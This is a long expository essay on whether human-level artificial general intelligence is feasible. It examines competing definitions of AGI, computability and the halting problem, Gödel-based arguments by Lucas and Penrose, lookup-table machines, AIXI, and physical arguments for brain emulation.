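# Is human-level artificial general intelligence feasible, given what machines already do better than people?

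## The question and the argument from machine superiority

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, or that can learn to. Narrow AI, such as a pocket calculator or a chess program, handles one task or a small family of tasks. Machines overtook people at arithmetic and exact recall decades ago, and have since overtaken them at many other tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions a proof about the equations of fluid flow and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. Some people conclude from this record that human-level AGI is feasible. They reason that every human task is computable and that general intelligence is nothing more than the ability to do those tasks. Their opponents reply that some human abilities cannot be computed,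 or that success at many separate tasks never amounts to general intelligence.

Mark Gubrud used the term in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper on future arms races, for systems that rival the human brain and can replace it in industrial and military work. Shane Legg came up with it independently in 2001 or 2002, when Ben Goertzel was looking for a book title to replace "Real AI", as Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*

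The meaning of "AGI" now matters commercially. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with the words "Welcome to the AGI era", as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra meets the definition. Musser observed in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026) that by some older definitions AGI arrived years ago, while by others today's systems still lack essential faculties.

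### What counts as AGI

Definitions of artificial general intelligence differ mostly on two choices, which Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) use to map them in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. The first is whether the system must already be able to do the tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is whether the tasks include all tasks, all those people can do, or only the important ones among those people can do.

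Some definitions of AGI are based on what a system can do, and others on what it can learn. A definition based on doing would favour a program that plays a thousand games at master level but cannot learn a new one over a program that plays none but can master any game after an evening's practice. A definition based on learning would favour the second program. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by what it does, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition in the book that Goertzel edited also includes the ability to learn to solve problems unknown to the system when its makers built it. The AI researcher François Chollet went further in 2019 and defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency, or how little experience a system needs to become good at something new.

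Both kinds of definition have a known weakness. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) points out that a very large collection of narrow abilities can come close to satisfying a doing definition without having whatever the definition was meant to capture. Under a learning definition, a system with broad enough prior training can appear to be learning a task that its training has in effect already covered.

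The choice of tasks matters just as much. At the widest extreme stands a score that Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which averages a system's performance over every computable task:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the system, the sum runs over all computable tasks μ, V(π, μ) is the reward that π can expect in μ, and K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that generates μ. Simple tasks therefore count for more than complicated ones. Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score as a standard of comparison and note that the agent with the highest possible score is incomputable. So no machine or person will reach that score.

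The weights in that sum matter. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that every learning method has the same expected error when averaged evenly over all possible tasks. Suppose a learner has seen the digits 0, 0, 0 and must predict the next one. Of all the binary sequences that begin this way, half continue with 0 and half with 1, so every prediction rule is right half the time. A learner does better than chance only if some sequences are more likely than others and its assumptions match the likely ones. Calling a system "able to learn anything" is therefore uninformative unless the range of tasks is stated.

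Human-level AGI avoids this trouble by taking its tasks from human life, though it then needs a reference group. Genewein and colleagues mean the median person on most cognitive tasks. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, mean a well-educated adult, and they test ten broad abilities from the psychology of human intelligence, leaving out motor skills. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, would compare systems with a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. The most demanding standard that *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes is the best human professional at virtually every cognitive task. (Goldfeder and colleagues deny that even people are general in any meaningful way.)

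These differences can reverse the answer. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checked it against five families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The evidence supported the claim only under definitions based on task performance. It did not support the claim under definitions based on psychological tests, levels of capability or learning efficiency, and economic definitions could not be applied without data on how much labour the systems replace. One person did the scoring, so the exact tally deserves little weight, but "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" is still neither true nor false until someone specifies which humans, which tasks and under what conditions.

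### One multiplication, three mechanisms

The word "computable" needs equal care, and a small sum is enough to introduce it: 317 × 913 = 289,421.

A clerk can multiply 317 by 913 with paper and pencil by splitting 913 into 3, 10 and 900, multiplying 317 by each, and adding the products 951, 3,170 and 285,300. The clerk needs a table of single-digit products and a rule for carrying, but doesn't need to know what the numbers are for.

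On a crank-driven calculating machine, the operator sets the input wheels to 317 and turns the crank three times. The operator then shifts the carriage one place and turns the crank once, then shifts the carriage again and turns the crank nine times. Each turn adds 317 at the current decimal place. Whenever a wheel passes from 9 to 0, it moves the next wheel forward by one. After thirteen turns, the register shows 289,421.

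A simple program on an electronic computer multiplies in binary. Since 913 = 512 + 256 + 128 + 16 + 1, the program adds five copies of 317, each doubled the right number of times: 162,304 + 81,152 + 40,576 + 5,072 + 317. The total is 289,421 again.

The three processes have almost nothing physical in common, and even their intermediate numbers differ, but they compute the same function, in the mathematical sense of a fixed pairing of inputs with outputs. Calling a task computable is a claim about the function and leaves the mechanism open, so a machine can match a person at a task without working the way the person does.

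A function is computable if there is an effective method, such as long multiplication, for calculating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* defines an effective method by four conditions: it consists of finitely many exact instructions; it gives the right result after finitely many steps if nobody makes a mistake; a person could in principle carry it out with paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity from that person.

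Alan Turing made this informal idea precise in 1936 with an idealised clerk, now known as a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, a head that scans one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For each combination of internal state and scanned symbol, the table specifies what to write, which way to move the head and which state comes next. For example, a Turing machine for multiplication that starts with 317 and 913 on its tape halts with 289,421 on it.

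Turing also described a universal machine, which reads another Turing machine's rule table and input from its tape and carries out those rules. De Mol (2025), in *Notes to Turing Machines*, connects this treatment of programs as data with the design of the modern stored-program computer. Treating programs as data lets a phone multiply, play chess and translate Portuguese with the same hardware.

There are also functions that no Turing machine can compute. The standard example is the halting function h. If we number all Turing machines, h(n) is 1 if machine n eventually stops and 0 if it runs forever. Each value is definite, but no single Turing machine gives the right answer for every n.

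### Four senses of "feasible"

A machine is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, which is a weak condition. For example, a Turing machine might take one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on. Because 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2, it would finish infinitely many steps in two seconds, and it could compute any value of the halting function. This description is consistent, though nobody has shown how to build such a machine. Mathematical proof bears on logical possibility because it can establish that no Turing machine computes a given function. The argument then depends on whether people compute it.

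A machine is physically possible if the laws of nature allow it. The evidence comes from physics, especially from what it implies about brains, since a brain is a physical object that already performs at the human level.

Tractability depends on how much computation a method needs. To check whether a formula of logic is true under all circumstances, a clerk can list every combination of "true" and "false" for its variables. The method is effective by the definition above, but n variables need 2ⁿ rows. Ten variables need 1,024 rows, and a hundred need about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which would take a computer checking a billion rows a second some 40 trillion years. The work in long multiplication grows much more slowly. Two n-digit numbers need n² single-digit products, so a pair of hundred-digit numbers needs only 10,000. Complexity theory studies such growth. For AGI, the relevant quantities are the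 computation needed to run a human-level system and the computation needed to find one, for instance by training on data. The second could be enormous even if the first were small.

Lastly, AGI may be reachable by known methods, meaning that engineers could build it with existing techniques or direct extensions of them, using data and computing power they can realistically obtain. The historical record, controlled tests against people and the observed achievements of current systems all bear on this sense, as does expert opinion, mostly as a forecast. A working AGI would settle the question in all four senses, so the claim that one already exists is especially important. Conceptual analysis is needed separately to determine what a system would have to do to count as AGI.

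### The argument, step by step

Put as strongly as its wording allows, the argument from machine superiority runs as follows.

1. Each task that people perform is computable.
2. General intelligence is nothing beyond the performance of such tasks.
3. Machines already surpass people at many of these tasks.
4. Therefore human-level AGI is feasible.

People often defend step 1 by appeal to the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules. The main objection is that the thesis covers only work done by following rules. Some textbooks state it more broadly, and Harvey Mudd College's course page *Turing Machines* extends it to "any realistic model of general computation", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against such extensions. Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any Turing machine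 can compute, and he argued that this includes everything a clerk can do by rote. Neither the proof nor the argument establishes whether a person who finds a proof or comforts a friend is following an effective method. In many such cases it is unclear what function a machine would have to compute, since there is, for example, no single correct letter of condolence.

One objection to step 2 is that it mistakes a list of accomplishments for the ability behind them. If general intelligence is defined by learning, it is measured by how a system handles tasks that nobody listed, and a collection of narrow skills may be no help with those. Some philosophers object instead that a machine could pass every performance test and still have no subjective experience. Goldfeder and colleagues set this objection aside because no test could settle it. It also has little force against definitions of AGI that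 mention only what a system can do or learn.

Hardly anyone disputes step 3 for arithmetic or chess. The word "many" is harder to defend, because the number of tasks at which machines beat people depends on which tasks are counted. When Hendrycks and colleagues tested GPT-5 in 2025, it earned full marks for mathematics and none for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain what one has just learned. The model would have looked superhuman on a list of mostly mathematical tasks and severely impaired on a list of mostly memory tasks. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but the count still depends on the tasks chosen.

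Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Musser distinguishes how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it can do. Pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, neural networks trained to predict text, were general but barely articulate. Further victories at single tasks improve performance but may not widen the range. The traditional form of this objection, which LessWrong's page on AGI skepticism gives as typical, is that all existing AI is narrow and shows no sign of becoming general. That is hard to defend for a model like Astra, which formats a legal contract, builds a 3D game and drafts a tax return in OpenAI's demonstrations. Genewein and colleagues make a milder claim that is easier to defend, which is that current models are superhuman in many respects but not yet general enough.

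The meaning of "feasible" also shifts during the argument. Steps 1 and 2 show at most that suitable programs exist, not how hard they would be to find or run. Step 3 is evidence about known methods, but only for the tasks where those methods have already worked.

The argument also has a purely logical gap. According to step 1, for each task there is a machine that performs it, but the conclusion requires one machine that performs them all, which does not follow. The halting function proves that this inference can fail for computers. For any particular n, its value is 0 or 1, so either the machine that always prints 0 or the one that always prints 1 gives the correct answer, even if nobody can tell which. Yet no Turing machine gives the correct answer for every n. Step 4 therefore needs a premise of its own. The example is not evidence against human-level AGI, because people cannot answer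 all halting questions either, as far as anyone knows.

If general intelligence is defined as doing every task on a finite list, defenders of the argument can justify the step from "each" to "all", at least in principle. Given ten thousand tasks and a program for each, a universal machine can store all the programs and run whichever one is needed. Something must still recognise which one that is, since real work seldom arrives with a label, but that recognition is one more task for the list. If general intelligence is instead defined as learning, the system must come up with a program for a task that its makers never listed. A universal machine doesn't help with that, because it runs only the programs it receives.

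## Mathematical arguments about whether human tasks are computable

### Turing's clerk

Turing's 1936 paper introducing his machines gives the best support for the claim that each task people perform is computable. Turing started from a person doing a calculation and asked what that person could be doing at each moment. Epstein and Carnielli (1989) reprint the paper's central passage in *Turing and Post on Computability*.

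Turing's clerk writes symbols on paper ruled into squares. A single strip of squares is enough, because the two-dimensional layout of a sum is only a convenience. The clerk can use only finitely many different symbols, since among infinitely many some would be too similar to tell apart. Turing assumed finitely many states of mind for the same reason. The clerk can also take in only a limited number of squares at a glance. For example, nobody can tell sixteen nines in a row from fifteen without counting. Turing split the work into the smallest possible steps, in each of which the clerk changes at most one symbol or moves a limited distance along the strip, and perhaps enters a new state of mind. The state of mind and the symbols in view determine the step. A finite table can therefore list what the clerk does in every case, and a machine that follows the table does the clerk's work.

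"State of mind" looks like the weak point of the argument, so Turing gave a second version without it. In this version, the clerk stops after every step, leaves a note explaining how to carry on, then goes away and forgets everything. The note and the symbols on the paper determine everything that follows, and a machine can follow such notes.

Turing admitted that such arguments appeal to intuition and are therefore mathematically rather unsatisfactory. Emil Post, who arrived at almost the same model independently in 1936, regarded equating calculation with this kind of process as a hypothesis about the mathematical powers of *Homo sapiens* that needs continual verification. Ninety years later, the hypothesis has no accepted counterexample. Some theorists have described machines that would compute more than Turing's, but the logician Martin Davis objected that they do so only by violating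 the finiteness conditions in Turing's analysis, as *Martin Davis* (2025) recounts. An obvious example is a machine that completes infinitely many steps in two seconds.

Turing's analysis makes a strong case that rule-following is computable. But it assumes a person who already has the rules, so it doesn't settle whether all thinking is rule-following.

### A table of every answer

A much simpler argument doesn't depend on how people think. Any behaviour of bounded length is a finite function, meaning it has finitely many possible inputs, and every finite function is computable because a machine can look up the answers in a table.

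Take all texts of 1,000 characters in an alphabet of 30 characters, enough for the letters, a space and a few punctuation marks. There are 30 choices for each position, so the number of texts is

30^1000 = 10^(1000 × 1.4771…) ≈ 10^1477

A finite table could pair each text with a reply that a sensible person might give. A Turing machine can find the right row by comparing characters one at a time, so the function from texts to replies is computable, however people came up with the replies. This applies even to letters of condolence, because the table needs only one acceptable letter for each bereavement, even if many others would have been just as good.

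The philosopher Ned Block described a machine of this kind in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It stores every string of sentences that could make up an hour's typed conversation in which one party always responds sensibly. When the interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator then types C, the machine searches for strings that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. Because the machine matches the whole conversation so far, each reply fits what was said earlier.

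Block estimated the size of the collection. He took the number of grammatical twenty-word English sentences to be 10^30, supposed that 10^15 of them make sense, and allowed a hundred sentences for the hour. That gives (10^15)^100 = 10^1500 strings, far more than the number of particles in the universe.

He also extended the idea from typing to everything a person does. If a device rounded off all the light, sound and pressure reaching someone's senses finely enough, the person would behave exactly as before. Only finitely many rounded sensory histories are possible in a finite time, so a table could in principle list a response to each and control a robot. Allowing conversations of any length doesn't change this, because a human can only talk for a lifetime, and a table covering a whole lifetime is larger but still finite.

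Block was arguing against the idea that behaviour is enough for intelligence. He thought his machine had "the intelligence of a toaster", because all the cleverness belonged to the programmers who composed the strings. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, replies that nobody need have composed the strings. Programmers could start with a working computational model of a mind and expand it automatically into a table, which would then be an optimised version of an intelligent program. Either way, the hard part is producing the table, because someone must first think up an astronomical number of replies or have a program that already produces good ones.

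The proof that a bounded task is computable therefore takes only a few lines, but it doesn't help anyone perform the task. Nobody can store 10^1477 rows in a universe with roughly 10^80 atoms, so a usable program has to exploit regularities that make most of the rows unnecessary. The dispute is about how short and fast such a program could be, and how anyone would find it.

*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that AGI is impossible, not merely distant, because engineers would have to model systems that mathematics cannot adequately model. Yet for any bounded stretch of human activity, a program with the right behaviour exists. The argument would therefore have to show that engineers cannot obtain that program, either by deriving it from equations or by training on examples.

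### Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem

The best-known mathematical argument against machine minds concerns an unbounded ability to recognise truths of arithmetic. It relies on a theorem about formal systems that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a machine can check every step of a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation.

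Gödel gave each formula and each proof a code number, which turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. For any formal system F that contains basic arithmetic, he could then construct an arithmetical sentence G that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, some number would code that proof. F can verify such facts by calculation, so it would also prove that G has a proof. That contradicts G, so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and since this is what G states, G is true.

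Gödel's second theorem follows from the first. The reasoning in the last paragraph is elementary enough to formalize in F, so F proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved "F is consistent", it would prove G, which a consistent F cannot do. So a consistent system of this kind cannot prove the usual formula for its own consistency.

The philosopher John Lucas applied the first theorem to minds. The argument of Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, runs as follows.

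1. A machine has finitely many parts, and hence only finitely many kinds of operation and built-in assumptions.
2. We can write the assumptions as axioms and the operations as rules of inference. The statements that the machine can produce as true are then the theorems of a formal system.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, Gödel's method yields a sentence that it cannot produce as true.
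4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that the sentence is true.
5. Therefore no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An engineer might respond by adding the missing sentence as a new axiom, but the enlarged machine then has a Gödel sentence of its own. A mechanism that keeps adding Gödel sentences doesn't help either, because a finite rule generates the whole infinite series, and Gödel's method applies to the system that includes the rule. The logician Hartley Rogers suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements provisionally and drops them if they lead to contradictions. Lucas answered that such a machine must choose its statements either at random, which would make it a poor imitation of intelligence, or by definite rules, which would expose it to Gödel's method again. He compared the dispute to a game in which his opponent first names a particular machine and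 Lucas then points to a sentence it cannot prove.

If Lucas is right, minds and machines differ in what they can do as well as in how they do it. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction to sort objections to conscious machines, and places appeals to non-computable abilities among the objections about inputs and outputs. No finite record of behaviour could reveal such a difference, because a machine could answer any fixed number of questions correctly from a table of the right answers. Lucas's argument must therefore be about what an idealised mathematician could do with unlimited time and paper, so it has little bearing on AGI. Most adults have never recognised a Gödel sentence, and a machine that fails to recognise its own Gödel sentence could still match the median adult at everything that adult does.

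### Mistakes and consistency

Turing considered the mathematical objection in 1950, eleven years before Lucas's paper. He replied that people often give wrong answers too, and that someone who catches out a machine has won a "petty triumph" over that one machine, not over all machines. Lucas answered that he was not asking who is superior. He argued that if a mind can do even one trivial thing that a given machine cannot, then the mind is not that machine, and that the same holds for any other machine.

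Step 3 of Lucas's argument applies only to consistent machines. In standard logic, a system that contains a contradiction can prove every formula, so an inconsistent machine has no Gödel sentence that it can't prove. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (Charlesworth, 2019) concludes that Gödel's theorem applies to people only if they never make mistakes and reason solely by formal rules. Experiments contradict both assumptions. When asked to estimate magnitudes, for example, a third of the participants were wrong by roughly 30,000 per cent. Mathematicians can be confident that the rules of arithmetic are consistent without thinking that the people who use them are, just as chess players sometimes produce illegal positions although the rules of chess never do. A machine that has to match people can also make mistakes, and then the theorem doesn't limit it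 in the way Lucas needs.

Even an ideal mathematician who never makes mistakes would need more than Gödel's reasoning to take step 4. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960 that the reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this too. To assert G outright, a person has to know that F is consistent. Most mathematicians feel sure of this for Peano arithmetic, the standard system of axioms for the whole numbers, because the axioms are so simple. Nobody has comparable grounds for trusting a system that captures everything a mathematician could ever prove, and whose rules might amount to a description of a brain. Each step in a person's proof may be obvious even if the rules that produced it are too complicated to survey. Lucas acknowledged that there is "no absolute proof" of the machine's consistency.

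Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion in a 1951 lecture. In Charlesworth's paraphrase, at least one of two things is true: no computer program can accurately simulate the human mind, or there is a particular true statement of arithmetic that the human mind cannot master. Suppose that a program captures human mathematical reasoning and that this reasoning is consistent. Then the arithmetical statement of the program's consistency is true, but the program cannot prove it, so people can't either. Lucas's conclusion requires ruling out the second possibility, and Gödel's theorem doesn't do that. Charlesworth objects that even Gödel's either-or assumes infallible reasoners. His replacement, which drops that assumption, says that cognition is non-computational, or has a blind spot about itself, or both, but it doesn't decide between them either.

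In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov (2026) challenges the argument by disputing the claim that a formal system cannot prove its own consistency. Consistency is usually expressed by a formula stating that for every x, x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic cannot prove this formula, but Artemov maintains that the formula is stronger than consistency itself. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in "non-standard" structures, which contain extra elements beyond 0, 1, 2 and so on. The words "for every x" cover those elements too, although they code no real proof. Artemov replaces the formula with an infinite list of statements: 0 is not the code of such a proof, 1 is not, 2 is not, and so on.

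For this list he gives a computable procedure s and shows that Peano arithmetic proves

∀x [ s(x) is a proof of "x does not code a proof of 0 = 1" ]

Given a number that codes a derivation, the procedure works out how complex the derivation's formulas are. It then constructs a definition of truth adequate for formulas up to that complexity and shows that every line of the derivation is true by that definition. Since 0 = 1 is not true by that definition, the derivation cannot contain 0 = 1.

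Artemov takes the result to undercut Lucas and Penrose. It does weaken the idea that a machine can offer nothing in support of its own consistency, but Gödel's theorem still stands, and Lucas needs only one sentence that the machine cannot prove. Artemov also discusses a further difficulty, which is that a trick procedure satisfies a theorem of the same form. If x did code a proof of 0 = 1, the trick would derive the desired statement from that contradiction. Artemov excludes this procedure because it doesn't correspond to a genuine argument for consistency. That judgement comes from outside the formal system, although he rightly notes that the traditional reading of Gödel's formula depends on a judgement of the same kind.

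*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (Buono, 2026) restates the argument more crudely. It claims that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system, including a language model with fixed weights, fails to produce at least one theorem about its own limits, because rules for rewriting symbols cannot yield conclusions about the rules themselves. Gödel's code numbers make such conclusions possible, and Peano arithmetic proves that if it is consistent, it is incomplete. The paper also claims that a program can decide which statements such a system derives, because all the derivations can be listed. Listing them confirms the statements that appear, but never shows that a missing statement won't appear later. Even without these errors, the result would separate people from machines only if human reasoning is not a finite system, since otherwise it would apply to people too.

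### Penrose's second argument

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the Gödel argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, Chalmers (1995) finds two separate arguments in the later book and considers the second much more interesting, though most readers had ignored it. This second argument is meant to avoid the objection about consistency by deriving consistency from the opponent's own hypothesis.

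Penrose (1996) restated this argument in a reply to nine critics. Let F be a formal system, and let "I am F" mean "F contains every method of mathematical proof that people could in principle use". A mathematician who is shown F reasons as follows.

1. Suppose that I am F.
2. Then F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, because it consists of valid methods of proof. If we add the statement "I am F" to F, the resulting system F′ is sound too.
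3. So the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and F′ cannot prove it.
4. But I have just worked out that this sentence is true, using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F. Those are exactly the resources of F′.
5. This is a contradiction, so I am not F.

The mathematician never has to inspect F and certify that it is consistent, which is what makes the argument more ingenious than Lucas's.

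Chalmers and another critic, Daryl McCullough, located the fault in step 2. They argued that a reasoner's certainty of being sound leads to a contradiction by itself. Their argument does not depend on F being computational, so it would apply equally to a mind that no computer could simulate. If they are right, the contradiction in step 5 discredits the mathematician's certainty and has no special bearing on computers.

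Penrose replied that a reasoner can trust itself without paradox if its assertions are restricted. He imagined a reasoner that asserts every true statement of the form "this Turing machine never halts" and nothing else. It can believe that all its assertions are true, but that belief does not have the permitted form, so the reasoner never asserts it and the paradox doesn't arise. He held that his own argument needs only statements of this form.

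The example shows that trusting oneself need not be paradoxical, but Penrose's imagined reasoner is not a computer, since it would need a source of answers to halting questions. The consistency of F is itself a statement of the permitted form, so a consistent computational reasoner that knew its own rules could never prove it, however much it trusted itself. A defender of machine minds can accept this and deny that people know step 2 for certain. Penrose justified step 2 by saying that the whole point of mathematical proof is to instil belief, but people have believed in unsound methods before. Gottlob Frege trusted the axioms on which he founded arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

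The logician Solomon Feferman found technical faults in the book. Penrose had misunderstood omega-consistency, a stronger condition than ordinary consistency, and had used "sound" in two different senses. Penrose conceded both points, replaced omega-consistency with consistency and maintained that his main argument survived. The two senses of "sound" matter to the dispute above because how much a mathematician must know about F depends on which kind of soundness the argument requires.

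The Gödel arguments establish that nobody can be a consistent machine, know exactly which machine they are, and also prove that the machine is consistent. A person could still be a machine without meeting all three conditions. For example, people don't have a complete description of the rules by which they think, so they wouldn't know exactly which machine they are. Penrose drew the stronger conclusion that human understanding is non-computable, and then looked for non-computable physics in the brain.

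### Whether people can solve the halting problem

The halting function from the previous section would be a better candidate for a human advantage, since we know that no Turing machine computes it. Suppose that a program A takes any other program and correctly reports whether it stops. We can then write a program D that runs A on D itself. If A reports that D stops, D goes into an endless loop. If A reports that D never stops, D stops at once. A is wrong in both cases, so A cannot exist.

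If people could answer every halting question, they could do something that no Turing machine can, but the evidence suggests they can't. Consider a program that searches for whole numbers that satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ, with a, b and c at least 1 and n greater than 2, and stops when it finds some. Fermat's Last Theorem states that it never stops. Mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove this, developing new mathematics over generations. (Machines now also find proofs of open problems, including the one about fluid flow.) A program can search in the same way for a counterexample to many other conjectures about whole numbers, and a person who could answer every halting question could settle them all. As far as anyone has shown, the halting problem limits people just as it limits machines.

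Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, use a variant of D to argue for a more specific human advantage. They allow an AI system to answer "don't know", and they define three properties:

- The system is accurate if it never gives a wrong answer.
- A group of people trusts it if they assume that it is accurate.
- It reasons at the human level if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

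They prove that no system can have all three properties. In the simplest case, the system is a program A that always gives some answer. A second program, D, loops forever if A reports that D stops, and stops if A gives any other answer, including "don't know". If A is accurate, it can never report that D stops, because D would then loop. So A gives some other answer, and D stops. People who trust A can follow this proof and conclude that D stops, but A cannot tell them so. They also prove similar results for planning, for finding paths through networks, and for systems that state well-calibrated probabilities instead of definite answers.

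The theorem is correct, but its conclusion depends heavily on how it defines human-level reasoning. The people in the proof know that A is accurate, which A itself may not assume. A second machine given that assumption could produce the same proof. If being accurate and trusted rules out human-level reasoning, it does so for people too. Suppose that D consults Alice, who never makes mistakes, instead of a computer. Bob trusts Alice, so he can prove that D stops, but Alice cannot report this without making it false. Nobody would conclude from this that Alice reasons below the human level. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they do not aim to separate human reasoning from AI in general, and that looser definitions may allow a system to be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

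A related result, Rice's theorem, concerns recognising an AGI. Henry Gordon Rice published it in 1953, and it states that no program can decide, for every program, whether the function that program computes has a given property, unless all such functions or none have it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof. Let q be a function with the property, and suppose that the function with no outputs lacks it. To find out whether a machine M stops on an input w, write a program that runs M on w and then computes q if M stops. The new program's function has the property exactly when M stops on w, so a program that could always detect the property would solve the halting problem.

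If being an AGI is a property of the function that a program computes, no general procedure can determine for every possible program whether it is an AGI. This does not rule out the existence of an AGI, and examiners can still test a particular system by giving it a finite set of tasks with a time limit and marking its answers. *The Relativity of AGI* likewise does not treat the limits of verification as an argument against progress in AI.

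### Ideal agents

Some arguments for impossibility start from an ideal agent instead of a human being. The best-known such agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined as a mathematical standard of intelligence. AIXI would get the highest possible score on the measure of intelligence that he and Legg proposed.

AIXI considers every program that could have generated its observations so far. It gives each ℓ-bit program the weight 2^(−ℓ), predicts the results of each possible course of action by taking a weighted average over these programs, and chooses the course with the highest expected reward. Suppose it has observed 0101010101. A short program that repeats "01" forever fits these observations, and so does a longer one that prints these ten digits and then only zeros. If the second program is 20 bits longer, it gets about a millionth of the weight, so AIXI expects the pattern to continue.

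To calculate the weights exactly, AIXI would need to determine which of infinitely many programs fit its observations. Some of them run forever without printing the next digit, and no general method can distinguish these from programs that are merely slow. This is the halting problem again, so no machine can implement AIXI exactly. Hutter also defined a computable version that limits the length and running time of the programs, but it is impractical because even a limit of 1,000 bits allows about 2 × 10^301 programs.

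People don't average over all possible programs either. They predict the next digit from a few patterns, often wrongly, and still live successfully. A machine doesn't need to be an ideal predictor to match them, just as a chess program doesn't need to play perfect chess to beat the world champion.

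## Physical arguments about whether a brain's behaviour can be computed

A table of replies shows that a program with human behaviour exists, but not how to find one. A more direct route, based on physics, is to copy something that already behaves like a person. The argument's premises are that a brain is a finite physical system and that a computer can simulate any such system. If both are true, a computer connected to suitable sensors and limbs can do what a brain does.

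### The Church–Turing–Deutsch principle

The second premise goes well beyond the Church–Turing thesis, which covers only people following rules. Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a universal computer working by finite means can perfectly simulate every finite physical system that could exist. This physical version of the thesis is now called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

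Here, a computer simulates a system "perfectly" if, whenever experimenters prepare the two in matching ways and make matching measurements on both, the possible results have the same probabilities. A computer works by finite means if each step involves only a finite part of it and follows a rule that someone could write down in full.

Turing machines don't meet this standard in classical physics. A pendulum in Newton's physics can hang at any angle in a continuous range, and there are more such angles than finite inputs for a Turing machine, so the machine can only approximate the pendulum. To solve this, Deutsch defined a universal quantum computer, whose memory obeys the laws of quantum mechanics. He argued that, as far as anyone knew, it could perfectly simulate every real finite system. It could also simulate idealised isolated systems to any desired accuracy.

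A quantum computer cannot compute any function of whole numbers that a Turing machine cannot. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, but the obvious method is far too slow for large systems. Describing a quantum system with n two-state parts generally takes 2ⁿ numbers, so 300 parts need about 2 × 10^90, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The principle therefore supports the view that simulating a brain is physically possible, but leaves open whether it could be done in a practical amount of time.

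Deutsch regarded the principle as an empirical claim, like the conservation of energy. No single experiment could refute it, because there are infinitely many programs and one of them might always simulate the apparent counterexample. A well-tested theory that contradicted the principle would refute it. For example, a theory might predict a device that reports, within a fixed time, whether any given program ever stops. Experimenters could test such a theory by running programs on an ordinary computer and looking for one that stops after the device has reported that it won't. No accepted theory predicts such a device, which is good evidence for the principle but doesn't prove it.

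An approximate simulation of a brain should be enough. Heat and chemical noise constantly disturb neurons, yet people can still add up a bill. If a simulation's errors are smaller than these disturbances, its thoughts may soon differ from the original brain's, but there is no reason to expect them to be worse.

### The emulation argument

In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) turned the argument from physics into a prediction. He used "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "emulation" for a simulation of internal processes detailed enough to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. His argument runs as follows.

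1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, we will be able to emulate this machine.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. Therefore, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

By "before long", Chalmers means within centuries. A nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban, among other things, might prevent human-level AI. He wrote that its arrival within three decades would surprise him, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

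Chalmers based the first premise on biology. Every organ appears to be a system of parts that interact according to laws, and the brain seems to be no exception. A dualist could reply that a non-physical mind changes how neurons behave. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he found little evidence for this stronger kind, though he didn't rule it out. The third premise is true almost by definition, because he measured intelligence by behaviour alone. An emulation that behaved like a person would count as intelligent even if it had no experiences.

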